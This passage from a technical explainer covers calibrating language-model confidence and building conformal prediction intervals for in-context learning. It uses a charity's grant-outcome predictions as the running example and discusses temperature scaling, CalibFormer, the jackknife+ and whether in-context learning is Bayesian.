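If the model then gives its prediction for the new application a probability of 0.80, the log-odds are 1.39. Dividing by 2.7 gives 0.52, which is a probability of about 0.63. The same temperature changes other probabilities as follows:

| Model's probability | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After scaling | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

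Only the 0.95 column is based on direct evidence. The charity never saw the model give 0.80 to a withheld case, so the 0.63 depends on the assumption that one temperature fits the whole range.

That assumption can fail. In the graded example near the start, the model gave 90% confidence to ten predictions, all of which were right, and 60% to ten others, of which five were right. It was underconfident on the first group and overconfident on the second. The best single temperature is about 0.63, which raises the 90% to 97% and the 60% to 66%. The second change increases the overconfidence, and the Brier score gets slightly worse, from 0.135 to 0.138.

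A temperature fitted to 20 cases is also imprecise. If the model had been right on 17 of the 20 cases at 0.95, the temperature would be 1.7 and the later prediction of 0.80 would become 0.69. With 13 right, the temperature would be 4.8 and the 0.80 would become 0.57. If the model got all 20 right, the fitted temperature would shrink towards zero and every later prediction would be nearly certain. To prevent this, the charity would have to set a lower limit on the temperature or count one imaginary error.

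Temperature scaling never changes which answer has the highest probability, so the measured accuracy still applies afterwards. With two outcomes and one temperature for all cases, it also keeps the confidences in the same order, so the AUROC, which measures discrimination, doesn't change.

### Platt scaling

Temperature scaling can't correct a model that leans towards one outcome. If the charity's model gives "paid" too much probability across the board, stretching or shrinking its log-odds won't help. Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999, adds a second number to shift them:

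$$p'=\sigma\bigl(a\,\mathrm{logit}(p)+b\bigr)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of one outcome, such as "paid". Setting $b=0$ and $a=1/T$ gives temperature scaling. With $a=1$ and $b=-0.5$, a probability of 0.60 for "paid" becomes 0.48, and the prediction changes to "refused". The charity would then have to measure accuracy again, because the 75% was measured on the uncorrected predictions.

The extra number also makes overfitting easier. If the charity fitted Platt scaling to the confidences in the graded example, it could match both groups exactly by turning 60% into 50% and 90% into 100%, but ten right answers in a row don't justify 100% confidence.

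Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested Platt scaling on the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), a system in which a language model searches the web, keeps a written summary of the evidence and ends with a probability for a yes-or-no question. BLF's prompt doesn't contain a set of solved cases, but the correction works the same way. Platt scaling fits a formula to the errors in past forecasts with known outcomes, then uses it to adjust the other forecasts.

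The questions came from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on nine sources, including prediction markets and economic databases. Murphy noticed that the errors differed by source. The forecasts tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on those from the database DBnomics. He therefore added an offset $\delta_s$ for each source $s$:

$$p'=\sigma\bigl(a\,\mathrm{logit}(p)+b+\delta_s\bigr)$$

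A source with few questions could easily get a large offset by chance. To prevent this, the fitting procedure adds a penalty of $\lambda\sum_s\delta_s^2$ to the loss, with $\lambda = 1$, so an offset moves far from zero only if enough forecasts from that source support it. A charity that applies to several funders could fit one offset per funder with the same penalty.

The gains were modest. Murphy reports them on the Brier Index, $100(1-\sqrt{\mathrm{BS}})$, where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50. In preliminary tests with the model Kimi K2.5, ordinary Platt scaling added 1.48 points and the version with offsets added 1.80. At an index of 70, a gain of 1.80 points lowers the Brier score from 0.090 to about 0.080. When the prompt included the market's own price, the gains fell to 0.72 and 0.98 points. Murphy attributes this to the market price already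 being an informative starting point, which leaves less to correct.

Murphy found no statistically clear overall gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even the effects he measured may be overstated. He corrected each forecast with a formula fitted to all the others, but many questions appeared more than once, with outcomes at seven, 30 and 90 days. The formula for a question's 30-day forecast could therefore use its seven-day outcome.

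### A calibrator trained on other tasks

A charity with 20 scored predictions can't reliably fit more than one or two numbers. Dhar and colleagues avoided this limit by learning the correction from other people's tasks. Their calibrator, CalibFormer, is a small neural network that takes a language model's record on the examples in a prompt and outputs the probability that the model's next prediction is right.

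The record comes from a single pass through the prompt. At each example, CalibFormer receives five numbers:

- the probability of the model's top answer
- the probability of its second choice
- whether its previous prediction was right (1 or 0)
- the probability it gave to the actual outcome of the previous example
- the squared gap between that probability and 1

Suppose the charity's model gives "refused" a probability of 0.85 on the eighth application. On the seventh, it gave the actual outcome a probability of only 0.30, so its prediction was wrong. The five numbers are then 0.85, 0.15, 0, 0.30 and 0.49. CalibFormer never receives the text of the applications, so the same network can be used for grant applications, medical questions or any other task with a fixed list of answers.

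The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 12 layers but only 0.61 million parameters. It processes the examples in order, so its output for the new case can depend on all of them. The final step finds the temperature that makes the language model's top probability match CalibFormer's estimate, then applies that temperature to all the possible answers, which leaves the prediction unchanged.

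Dhar and colleagues trained CalibFormer using three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b) and ten classification datasets, covering topics, emotions and toxic language, among others. They generated 5,000 prompts of 20 examples for each pairing of model and dataset. CalibFormer learned to predict whether each of the model's answers was right, but they counted CalibFormer's errors only from the sixth position onwards. Earlier positions provide little record to go on, and a network trained on them learned shortcuts that worked badly on new tasks.

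The three models were overconfident in similar ways, so CalibFormer could have learned simply to lower every confidence. To prevent this, the team altered some of the training data, making some of the models' probabilities less extreme and replacing some true labels with simulated ones. These changes added cases in which a model was nearly calibrated or confidently wrong.

### How well it worked

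The team tested CalibFormer on four models and eight tasks that it had not met in training. Two tasks concerned the use of software tools and two concerned harmful text. The others were sorting user requests by intent, medical exam questions, commonsense questions, and spotting statements about what might have been in Amazon reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash did only four of the eight. The table gives the average ECE in percentage points when the examples in each prompt were a random selection:

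| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 25.7 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 20.9 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 10.2 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2 | 8.2 | 4.5 |

The temperature scaling here used the same single-pass predictions as CalibFormer, but it fitted only one number, a new temperature for each prompt, and needed no second network. It achieved 16.6 points of the 18.5-point reduction on Phi-4-mini, but only about half of the reduction on Gemini. A variant that predicted each example from the same number of other examples did better on Gemini, with an ECE of 6.7, probably because the first predictions in a single pass are based on almost no examples.

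Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of both Qwen3.5 and Gemini, but it raised Qwen3.5's average Brier score from 0.308 to 0.321 and Gemini's from 0.246 to 0.261. This is probably because a temperature fitted to a few examples comes out too high for some prompts and too low for others. These errors can cancel in the ECE, which averages over many predictions, but not in the Brier score, which penalizes each prediction separately. CalibFormer lowered the average Brier score for all four models.

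Dhar and colleagues did not compare CalibFormer with the simplest rule, a constant confidence equal to the accuracy $p$. Their results for Phi-4-mini allow that comparison on the two tasks with only two labels, the Amazon reviews and Wikitoxic, a set of online comments. They sum the squared errors for both labels, which doubles the Brier score, so the constant rule scores $2p(1-p)$. The examples in each prompt were either random or the most similar to the new case.

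| Task and examples | Accuracy | Constant confidence | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, random | 78.0% | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.348 | 0.319 |
| Amazon, similar | 76.6% | 0.358 | 0.401 | 0.364 | 0.343 |
| Wikitoxic, random | 72.6% | 0.398 | 0.487 | 0.458 | 0.421 |
| Wikitoxic, similar | 78.4% | 0.339 | 0.373 | 0.354 | 0.325 |

The constant beats both the model's own probabilities and temperature scaling in all four rows. CalibFormer beats the constant in three of them. The comparison somewhat favours the constant, which uses the exact accuracy, a figure a user wouldn't know. Estimating the accuracy from 20 cases would add almost 0.02 to the constant's score. It would then be roughly level with temperature scaling on three rows and still well ahead of it on Wikitoxic with random examples.

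This evidence comes from one small model on two tasks, but it suggests the charity shouldn't expect much from its model's probabilities. Although they carry some information about which predictions are safe to trust, a simple correction may lose as much to noise as it gains from that information when the model is small and there are few past cases.

### Which parts of CalibFormer matter

The team removed parts of the method one at a time and measured the average ECE over the three open-weight test models. The full method had an ECE of 5.41 points, compared with 18.12 for the uncorrected probabilities. With only two of the five inputs, the probability of the top answer and whether the previous prediction was right, the ECE was 5.47. The other three inputs helped a little more when there were few examples and many possible labels.

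The choice of network also made little difference. A logistic regression, a far simpler model, had an ECE of 5.74 when the team gave it the record as a set of averages. Training CalibFormer on half the datasets raised its ECE to 5.83. Giving it a numerical representation of the text raised its ECE much more, to 8.46, because it learned features of the training tasks that didn't carry over.

Isotonic calibration did worst, at 11.06. It fits a step function from confidence to accuracy, restricted only in that it never decreases. That flexibility is useful with thousands of cases, but with five to 15 the steps mostly reflect chance.

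These results suggest that the improvement comes mainly from training on other tasks. CalibFormer can learn from many thousands of prompts how much to lower a confidence of 0.95 after, for example, five errors in 20. The charity's own 40 applications are too few to learn this from.

### Where the corrections failed

Dhar and colleagues also tried Jang and colleagues' bias correction, which divides the model's probabilities by their average over withheld examples. On Phi-4-mini it raised the average ECE from 25.7 to 27.8 and lowered accuracy from 59.0% to 56.2%. The ECE rose most on the task with 60 possible intents, from 21.2 to 28.9, and accuracy there fell from 58.5% to 51.1%. A short prompt can't include an example of every intent, so the average over its examples is probably a poor measure of the model's bias. The test wasn't entirely fair to the method, because it was meant to improve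 accuracy and was tested without the predictions for scrambled text.

Another alternative was to run the prompt five times with the examples in different orders and average the probabilities. This took five times as much compute and lowered the ECE on Phi-4-mini only to 21.4. Averaging removes some of the effect of order, but it doesn't correct a model that is overconfident in every order.

CalibFormer can slightly worsen calibration when a model is already well calibrated. On the Amazon reviews with similar examples, it raised the ECE of Qwen3.5 from 4.3 to 6.3 points, while temperature scaling raised it to 7.3. A user can't tell in advance whether a model is well calibrated on a new task, so the team recommends CalibFormer as a safe default. That seems reasonable on this evidence, since the harm was rare and small and the typical gain was large.

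Correcting the confidence also doesn't make the model's answers more accurate. With random examples in its prompt, Phi-4-mini was right only 26.4% of the time on WildGuard, a task with 15 labels for harmful content. CalibFormer cut its ECE from 46.5 to 9.3 points, which gives the user a fairly accurate warning that the model's answers are usually wrong.

CalibFormer has no theoretical guarantee. Most theory of in-context learning for classification assumes that cases are independent, but the predictions in a single pass share much of their context. The evidence for the method comes from eight tasks, so a charity with a different task has to assume that its model's errors resemble those the models made on these tasks. The models also answered directly, so the results don't cover a model that reasons step by step first.

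### Does this count as post-training?

None of these methods changes the language model's weights, so in that sense they involve no post-training. The charity would get the same predictions, and only the confidence attached to them would differ.

But the step that turns the measured error into a confidence does learn from data. Temperature scaling fits one number to the charity's own cases. CalibFormer is a second network, trained on labelled data for ten other tasks. The training took less than 30 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, and a user with a new task or a new language model doesn't have to repeat it. Because CalibFormer is trained, its results can't be credited to the language model's ability to judge itself from the prompt.

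### How the number of examples affects calibration

*A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of this question. It measured how the accuracy and ECE of LLaMA models changed as they were given between zero and eight examples. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, the first example raised the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 61% to 93% but nearly doubled its ECE, from 0.083 to 0.163. The ECE then fell steadily to 0.080 with eight examples.

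The researchers say that calibration generally gets worse at first and then improves, but this didn't happen on every dataset. On AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, one example cut the ECE from 0.261 to 0.043, and further examples changed it little. On CB, a small test of logical inference, the ECE rose from 0.069 to 0.312 with one example and was still 0.181 with eight.

The 7-billion-parameter model was also more accurate and better calibrated when its examples varied. It was right 95% of the time, with an ECE of 0.064, when the prompt contained eight different reviews, but 82% of the time, with an ECE of 0.111, when the prompt repeated one review and its label eight times. A set of near-identical applications would probably help the charity's model less than a varied set of the same size.

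Temperature scaling left mostly similar errors in two studies whose conclusions seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues concluded that it doesn't solve miscalibration, while Dhar and colleagues found large gains three years later. In the earlier study, using a separate temperature for each prompt brought the average ECE of LLaMA 2 7B to between 0.077 and 0.088 on three of four datasets and to 0.190 on the fourth, CB. The models in the later study averaged 0.07 to 0.09 after temperature scaling. The comparison is rough because the two studies calculated ECE differently. The largest gains in the later study came from Phi-4-mini and Gemma 4, which started at 0.26 and 0.21. LLaMA 2 had less error to remove, since it started at 0.09 to 0.12 on the three datasets other than CB, about level with Qwen3.5 and Gemini.

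Scaling-binning worked better in the 2023 study. This method fits a smooth correction, then sorts the cases into ten bins of equal size and gives every case in a bin the bin's average. It reduced the average ECE to about 0.01 on SST-2 and AG News. On RTE, another inference test, it reached only about 0.1 and did slightly worse than temperature scaling. It also needs many labelled cases outside the prompt. Dividing the charity's 20 withheld cases into ten bins would leave two in each.

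When the researchers fitted a temperature on prompts with no examples and applied it to prompts with three, the ECE on AG News rose from 0.121 to 0.160. A charity that plans to show the model 20 cases should therefore fit its temperature on prompts that also contain 20.

In tests on Phi-4-mini, Dhar and colleagues found that every recalibration method worked better with more examples in the prompt. Each extra example adds one more scored prediction to the record.

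### Free-form answers

The charity can also use longer labels. Suppose that instead of asking only whether the funder will pay, it distinguishes three outcomes: "paid in full", "paid in part" and "refused". To get the probability of "paid in part", it multiplies the model's probabilities for "paid", for "in" after "paid", and for "part" after "paid in". At each step, it considers only the words that could continue one of the three labels, so the three labels' probabilities add up to 1. Dhar and colleagues used this method for their tasks with many labels.

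The method doesn't work if the charity asks the model to predict the funder's reason for refusing, because there is no list of possible answers to multiply through. "The budget was too high" and "the project cost too much" mean the same thing, but the model's probability is split between them and many other wordings. Someone also has to judge whether an answer is right, and it isn't obvious how to score one that is partly right. The team notes that a graded score could replace the right-or-wrong signal, but that it would then be unclear what a calibrated confidence should match.

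Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, avoid the need for a list by scoring only the answers already in the prompt. For each example, they take the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of the known answer and compute their geometric mean. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the mean is 0.66. They combine three quantities into one score between 0 and 1:

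$$f=0.6\,\bar C+0.3\,R+0.1\,G$$

Here $\bar C$ is the average of these means over all the examples. $R$ is the 10th percentile of the individual token probabilities, which is low if the model assigns very low probability to some parts of the answers. $G$ is the average increase from one example to the next, counting any decrease as zero, and is meant to reward a model that improves with more examples.

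The pair used this score to improve the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. They repeatedly made small random changes to the embeddings and moved them in the direction that raised the score. The model's weights and the prompt's wording stayed the same. On 12 tasks built largely from random strings, so that the model couldn't rely on outside knowledge, average accuracy rose from 67% to 71% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 65% to 72% for Qwen3 4B and from 45% to 48% for Gemma 2 2B.

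Accuracy tended to rise more on tasks where the score rose more. This link was statistically significant for Llama, for Gemma, and for the three models together, but not for Qwen alone. On a task of deciding whether a list contained duplicates, Qwen's score rose a lot but its accuracy barely changed, because it had become more certain of "true" or "false" without getting better at choosing between them.

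The score is therefore not a confidence. A score of 0.7 doesn't mean that the model will be right 70% of the time, and Saglam and Kalogerias don't claim that it does. They tested whether raising the score raises accuracy, not whether a given score predicts a given accuracy. To get a confidence for free-form answers, the charity would still need someone to mark the withheld answers as right or wrong, and would then use the share marked right.

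### Models that don't reveal their probabilities

Temperature scaling and CalibFormer start from the model's probabilities, but many commercial services reveal few or none of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned at most 20 token probabilities per call, which is enough for a task with two labels, such as "paid" and "refused", but not for one with 60.

The charity could estimate the missing probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly. If 17 of 20 answers are "refused", the estimate is 0.85. Dhar and colleagues simulated this with 20 sampled answers per prediction from Phi-4-mini, and CalibFormer performed better than temperature scaling. With 20 samples, an answer whose true probability is 2% will usually not appear, so its estimated probability is zero. If that answer is correct, the log loss is enormous, and one such case can largely determine the fitted temperature.

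Sampling also takes a lot of compute. With 20 shown cases in the prompt, CalibFormer needs the model's predictions for those cases and for the new application. Each of these 21 predictions uses 20 sampled answers, for a total of 420. Each later application adds 20 more if the shown cases stay the same. A constant confidence of 75% takes 20 answers in total, one for each withheld case.

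## What does exchangeability require, and what does it guarantee?

The charity's score of 75% came from 20 past applications, and the charity wants to apply it to a 21st. It can do so if the 21 cases are exchangeable, which means their order carries no information. If someone wrote each case and its outcome on a card and shuffled the cards, nothing on them would help the charity pick out the new one.

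Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, give the formal definition. Let $Z_i$ be case $i$, with its description and outcome. The cases are exchangeable if, for every number of cases $n$ and every reordering $\sigma$,

$$P(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)=P(Z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,Z_{\sigma(n)})$$

The charity can make its 40 past applications exchangeable with one another by shuffling them before splitting them. It can't shuffle in the new application, because it always comes last. So the charity has to assume that the funder will treat the new application as it treated the old ones. Weighted methods can allow for some kinds of change in that treatment, but the basic guarantee assumes no change.

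### Independence and de Finetti's theorem

Statisticians often assume that cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same distribution and none affects the others. All i.i.d. cases are exchangeable, but exchangeable cases need not be independent.

Suppose the charity knows nothing about a funder and treats every payment rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The chance that the first application succeeds is 1/2. If it does, the chance for the second rises to 2/3, so the outcomes aren't independent. But the order still doesn't matter:

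- Paid, paid, refused: 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12
- Refused, paid, paid: 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12

Identically distributed outcomes aren't always exchangeable. Suppose a funder strictly alternates between paying and refusing, and the charity thinks either is equally likely to come first. Each application has a 50% chance of being paid, but "paid, refused, paid" has a probability of 1/2, while the reordering "paid, paid, refused" has a probability of zero.

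De Finetti's theorem connects exchangeability with independence. If a sequence of cases could go on forever and is exchangeable, then it behaves as if someone had picked a distribution once, kept it hidden, and drawn every case independently from it. For outcomes that are either "paid" or "refused", the hidden distribution is just a payment rate $\theta$. The probability of a particular sequence with $r$ payments in $n$ applications is

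$$\int_0^1\theta^{r}(1-\theta)^{n-r}\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta$$

where $\pi(\theta)$ describes how likely each rate was at the start. Past cases are useful because they are evidence about $\theta$. If the charity already knew the rate, outcomes alone would teach it nothing more about the next application.

The theorem can fail for short sequences. If two cards are drawn without replacement from a pack of one red and one black, the draws are exchangeable, but their colors never match, and no hidden rate could produce that pattern.

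The theorem also applies to the model's record of right and wrong predictions. With a fixed prompt, the model has some unknown accuracy on this funder, and exchangeability justifies treating its 15 right answers out of 20 as evidence about that accuracy. The posterior mean of 73% calculated earlier also depends on a uniform prior, which exchangeability doesn't supply.

### From ranks to an interval

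Conformal prediction gets a guarantee from exchangeability without any prior. The guarantee is easiest to see with numerical predictions. Suppose the charity also wants to know how many days the funder will take to decide. It shows the model 20 past waiting times, has it predict the other 20, and records each error, the number of days between the predicted and actual waiting times.

Split conformal prediction turns these errors into an interval:

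1. Choose a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, here 90%.
2. Sort the $n=20$ errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the $k$-th smallest, where $k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil=\lceil 18.9\rceil=19$.
4. Add this error to the model's prediction for the new application, and subtract it, to get the two ends of the interval.

If the 19th smallest error is 21 days and the model predicts 60 days for the new application, the interval is 39 to 81 days.

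The new application will also have an error, although the charity won't know it until the funder decides. If all 21 errors were sorted from smallest to largest, the new one would be equally likely to be in any of the 21 places, because the cases are exchangeable and we are assuming no ties. The new error is no larger than the 19th smallest withheld error exactly when it is in one of the first 19 places. The chance of that is 19/21, or about 90.5%, and ties can only raise it.

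This argument doesn't depend on how good the model is. A bad model's large errors widen the interval but don't change the coverage. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove the result for any way of scoring how badly an outcome fits a prediction. They warn that a poorly chosen score can make the intervals too large to be useful.

The $n+1$ in step 3 accounts for the new case. Taking 90% of 20 would give the 18th smallest error, which covers the new one only 18/21, or 86%, of the time. The $n+1$ also sets a minimum sample size. With eight withheld cases, even the largest error would cover the new one only 8/9, or 89%, of the time. The formula gives the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the interval is unbounded. A bounded 90% interval therefore needs at least nine withheld cases, and a 95% interval needs 19.

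### Coverage with one particular set of cases

The 90.5% is an average over all the sets of 20 cases the charity might have withheld. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) stresses that the coverage from any one set will differ from this average. If the charity happened to withhold 20 easy cases, its margin of 21 days would be too small, and it would use the same margin for every later application.

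For i.i.d. cases with no ties, the coverage given one set of withheld cases follows a $\mathrm{Beta}(k,\,n+1-k)$ distribution. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses this distribution to describe how often an unlucky set leads to poor coverage. For the charity, the distribution is $\mathrm{Beta}(19,2)$, which has a mean of 19/21 and a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The true coverage has a 7% chance of being below 80%.

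| Withheld cases | Error used | Average coverage | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9th smallest | 90.0% | 9.0 points |
| 20 | 19th smallest | 90.5% | 6.3 points |
| 40 | 37th smallest | 90.2% | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 91st smallest | 90.1% | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 901st smallest | 90.0% | 0.9 points |

With 20 cases, then, the charity can trust the method more than it can trust any single interval the method produces.

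### What each test design needs

The rank argument requires the new error to be comparable with the withheld ones, but only some of the test designs achieve this. The table assumes the charity has 40 exchangeable past cases and wants 90% coverage. It also includes full conformal prediction, which uses all 40 cases both to make the prediction and to measure the errors.

| Design | What else it needs | Guaranteed coverage | Calls for each new application |
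|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed split | A prompt chosen without looking at the withheld cases | 90% | 1 |
| Leave-one-out, simple interval | – | None | 1 |
| Leave-one-out, jackknife+ | A predictor that ignores the order of the shown cases | 80% | 40 |
| Single pass | – | None | 1 |
| Full conformal | A predictor that ignores the order of the shown cases | 90% | 2,001, if the charity tries 50 possible waiting times |

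**Fixed split.** Language models often give different answers when the examples in the prompt are reordered. This doesn't undermine the rank argument, because the charity uses the same prompt for every withheld case and for the new one, so the model and prompt together act as one fixed function from descriptions to predictions. Another order would give a function with different errors, but the argument would still hold. The charity only has to avoid picking the order that does best on the withheld cases, since its success on them would be partly luck.

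The shown cases don't have to resemble the new one either. If they came from a different funder, the interval would probably be wider but still valid. Hand-picking them is riskier, because if the charity shows the model the 20 clearest of its own 40 cases, the 20 it withholds will be harder than average and no longer exchangeable with the new one.

**Leave-one-out.** The charity could measure 40 leave-one-out errors, take the 37th smallest, and use it as the margin around a prediction made with all 40 cases. This method, called the jackknife, usually works, but Barber, Candès and colleagues proved in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019) that it has no general guarantee. They constructed an algorithm that always gets worse when given one more case, and the jackknife's coverage fell to zero. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) explains that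 the final predictor was given one more case than the predictors used to measure the errors, so its error isn't quite comparable with theirs.

The jackknife+ avoids this mismatch. Each of the 40 prompts leaves out one past case, and the charity uses that prompt to predict both the missing case and the new application. It then subtracts the size of the error on the missing case from the prediction for the new application to get a lower end, and adds it to get an upper end. The final interval runs from the fourth smallest of the 40 lower ends to the 37th smallest of the 40 upper ends.

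Barber and colleagues proved that this covers the truth at least $1-2\alpha$ of the time, so a 90% target guarantees only 80%. They also constructed examples showing that the factor of two is necessary. In practice, coverage is usually close to 90%. A more cautious version, which uses the lowest and highest of the 40 predictions, guarantees 90%, but its intervals are generally too wide.

The jackknife+ needs 40 extra calls for every new application. If the charity left out its cases in ten groups of four, it would need only ten extra calls, but the guarantee would drop to about 73%.

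The proof also assumes that the order of the cases a predictor learns from doesn't affect its predictions, but it does affect a language model's. The charity could shuffle the cases separately for each of the 40 prompts and use the same prompt for both of its predictions. That should be enough, because no case would then have an advantage from its position.

In a single pass through the prompt, the model predicts each case after seeing between 0 and 39 earlier ones, while it predicts the new application after seeing all 40. The early errors will usually be larger, so the interval will tend to be too wide, but this isn't guaranteed. The charity could restore the rank argument by inserting the new application at a random place among the others. But about half the time the model would then predict it from 20 or fewer cases, and the charity would have to repeat the pass for each possible waiting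 time.

### Choosing the shown cases for each query

Showing the model the past cases most similar to each new one often improves its predictions, but it gives every query a different prompt. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* that the guarantee can still hold. They draw the examples from a pool that contains none of the withheld or new cases.

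Suppose the charity sets aside 20 applications as the pool. For each of the other 20, and for the new one, it shows the model the five most similar applications from the pool. Once the pool is chosen, the pool, the selection rule and the model together form one fixed function, just as a fixed prompt and the model do. This function takes a description, looks up five examples and makes a prediction. The withheld errors and the new error all come from it, so they are exchangeable. This holds for every possible pool, so it also holds on average over pools.

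The argument fails if the withheld cases can serve as examples for one another. The examples for each withheld case would then be chosen from 39 candidates and those for the new case from 40, which is the same mismatch as in the jackknife. The accuracy estimate would still be reasonable, but the 90% guarantee would no longer hold.

The team used this design to select the relevant sentences from documents. They had a pool of 50 examples, or 20 for each type of request, and another 100 labelled documents to set the threshold. On seven tasks, their method removed more irrelevant text than hand-written prompts did at the same coverage, and on some it roughly halved the length of the remaining text.

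### Full conformal prediction, and a test of it

Splitting the data means that half of the charity's cases never help the model to predict. Full conformal prediction avoids this waste:

1. Guess a waiting time for the new application, such as 60 days.
2. Add the application to the 40 past cases as if the guess were true.
3. Calculate an error for each of the 41 cases in the same way.
4. Keep the guess if the new application's error is among the 37 smallest.
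5. Repeat for every other plausible waiting time. The guesses that remain are the prediction set.

If the guess is the true waiting time, all 41 cases are genuine, and the new one is equally likely to have any rank. Step 4 therefore keeps the true value with probability 37/41, or 90.2%.

In step 3, a language model can copy a case's outcome if it appears in the prompt, so the charity would have to leave each case out in turn. That would take 40 calls for each guess. Predicting the new application from the 40 past cases would take one more call in total, so 50 guesses would take 2,001 calls.

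Huang, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *From predictions to confidence intervals*, tested full conformal prediction on a much simpler kind of transformer. They pretrained it on random linear regression problems, so that it could read a set of numerical examples and predict the next value without any change to its weights. They compared three methods at a 90% target:

- full conformal prediction with the transformer
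- full conformal prediction with ridge regression, a standard statistical method that is close to ideal for these problems
- split conformal prediction with ridge regression

Each comparison included 1,000 runs with 100 test points per run. The two full conformal methods behaved very similarly, and their coverage approached 90% as the number of examples grew. Split conformal prediction varied more from run to run when there were few examples, as expected, because it uses only some of them to measure errors.

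The transformer was also slightly faster. With 50 examples, its median time was 0.31 seconds, compared with 0.41 for full conformal prediction with ridge regression and 0.40 for the split version. With 300 examples, the times were 0.38, 0.42 and 0.43 seconds, and their ranges overlapped. Ridge regression has to fit the data again for each guess, while the transformer only has to process the new guess.

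Coverage also held up when the team changed the range of the inputs or the size of the regression weights from those used in pretraining. This matches the theory, which requires the examples and the new case to be exchangeable with each other, not with the model's training data. The guarantee would still apply even if the charity's private files looked nothing like the text its model learned from.

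Huang, Rossi and colleagues recorded interval widths but compared the methods on coverage and time. This leaves open whether the intervals were narrow enough to use, since a method can reach 90% coverage with very wide ones. They also compared the distributions of the plausibility scores that decide which guesses each full conformal method keeps. These distributions differed most when the number of examples equalled the number of input variables, which coverage alone didn't reveal.

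The result doesn't directly apply to a chat model. The team removed the causal mask, which stops each token from using information from later tokens, so that their transformer would treat all examples alike. An ordinary language model has this mask and also uses token positions, so full conformal prediction has no guarantee with it unless the user randomizes the order of the examples.

### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

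Some researchers have suggested that a language model learns from its prompt as a Bayesian would, starting with a prior over hidden distributions and updating it with each case. By de Finetti's theorem, a model that treated the cases as exchangeable would have to behave this way. If the suggestion is right, a language model's sensitivity to the order of the cases would be a minor flaw in an otherwise coherent method.

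Falck and colleagues tested for exchangeability in 2024 by checking the martingale property, which every exchangeable model must have. Suppose the charity's model has read 50 outcomes and gives the next application a 60% chance of success. The model then generates the next 100 outcomes itself, one at a time, and predicts again. The new prediction may be higher or lower in any one run, but the average over many runs should still be 60%, because the made-up outcomes contain no new information. If the average drifts to 70%, the prediction has changed without any evidence, which the researchers call an "introspective hallucination".

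The experiments used three kinds of artificial data: coin flips with a known bias, numbers drawn from a bell curve, and short descriptions of patients with or without a symptom and a disease. They compared the language models with a Bayesian model given the same data.

- **Coin flips:** After 50 real flips, most models passed when they made up only 25 more. GPT-4 was the main exception. When they made up 100, violations were more common.
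- **Bell curve:** In the main test, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3 all clearly failed, while GPT-3.5 did not.
- **Patients:** GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models tested, both deviated.

The team also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty shrank as the number of coin flips increased. Uncertainty shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 than for the Bayesian model, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few flips.

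Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. They tested models that are now several generations old on deliberately simple data, so the details may not apply to current systems. Their work still gives users with few past cases a sensible reason not to have the model generate more and then treat those as evidence.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models aren't exactly exchangeable but question how much it matters. They measure the cost in log loss. Let $b$ be the ideal Bayesian prediction, $q^g$ the model's prediction when the examples are in order $g$, and $\bar q$ its average prediction over all orders. Then

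$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q^g)=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,\qquad J\ge 0$$

The KL terms are the extra loss from using the model's prediction instead of the ideal one, and $J$ is the part due to using a single arbitrary order. After 256 outcomes of an event with two possible results, the extra loss on the next prediction was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.011 bits for the 14B version. For comparison, guessing a fair coin flip has a loss of 1 bit.

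They also trained small transformers on coin flips to find the source of the order sensitivity. Reordering the flips changed the predictions of models that used any of four standard position encodings, but had no effect on models without position information.

On 1,200 questions from MMLU, the team gave Qwen2.5 7B eight examples in 16 different orders. The probability it assigned to the correct answer typically varied by about 1.6 percentage points between orders. Averaging the 16 predictions raised accuracy from 69.9% to 70.1%, which could easily be chance. The averaged prediction got 359 questions wrong, and the model got 319 of those wrong in every order. The effects were larger on other tasks. When the prompt contained passages of evidence for answering a question, averaging over orders reduced Qwen2.5 7B's loss per token by about ten times as much as Llama 3.1 8B's.

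The two papers are compatible. Chlon and colleagues measured single predictions from real data, while the clearest failures with coin flips in the 2024 study came after a model had generated a long series of cases, each based on the ones before it. Small errors in each prediction can build up over 100 steps.

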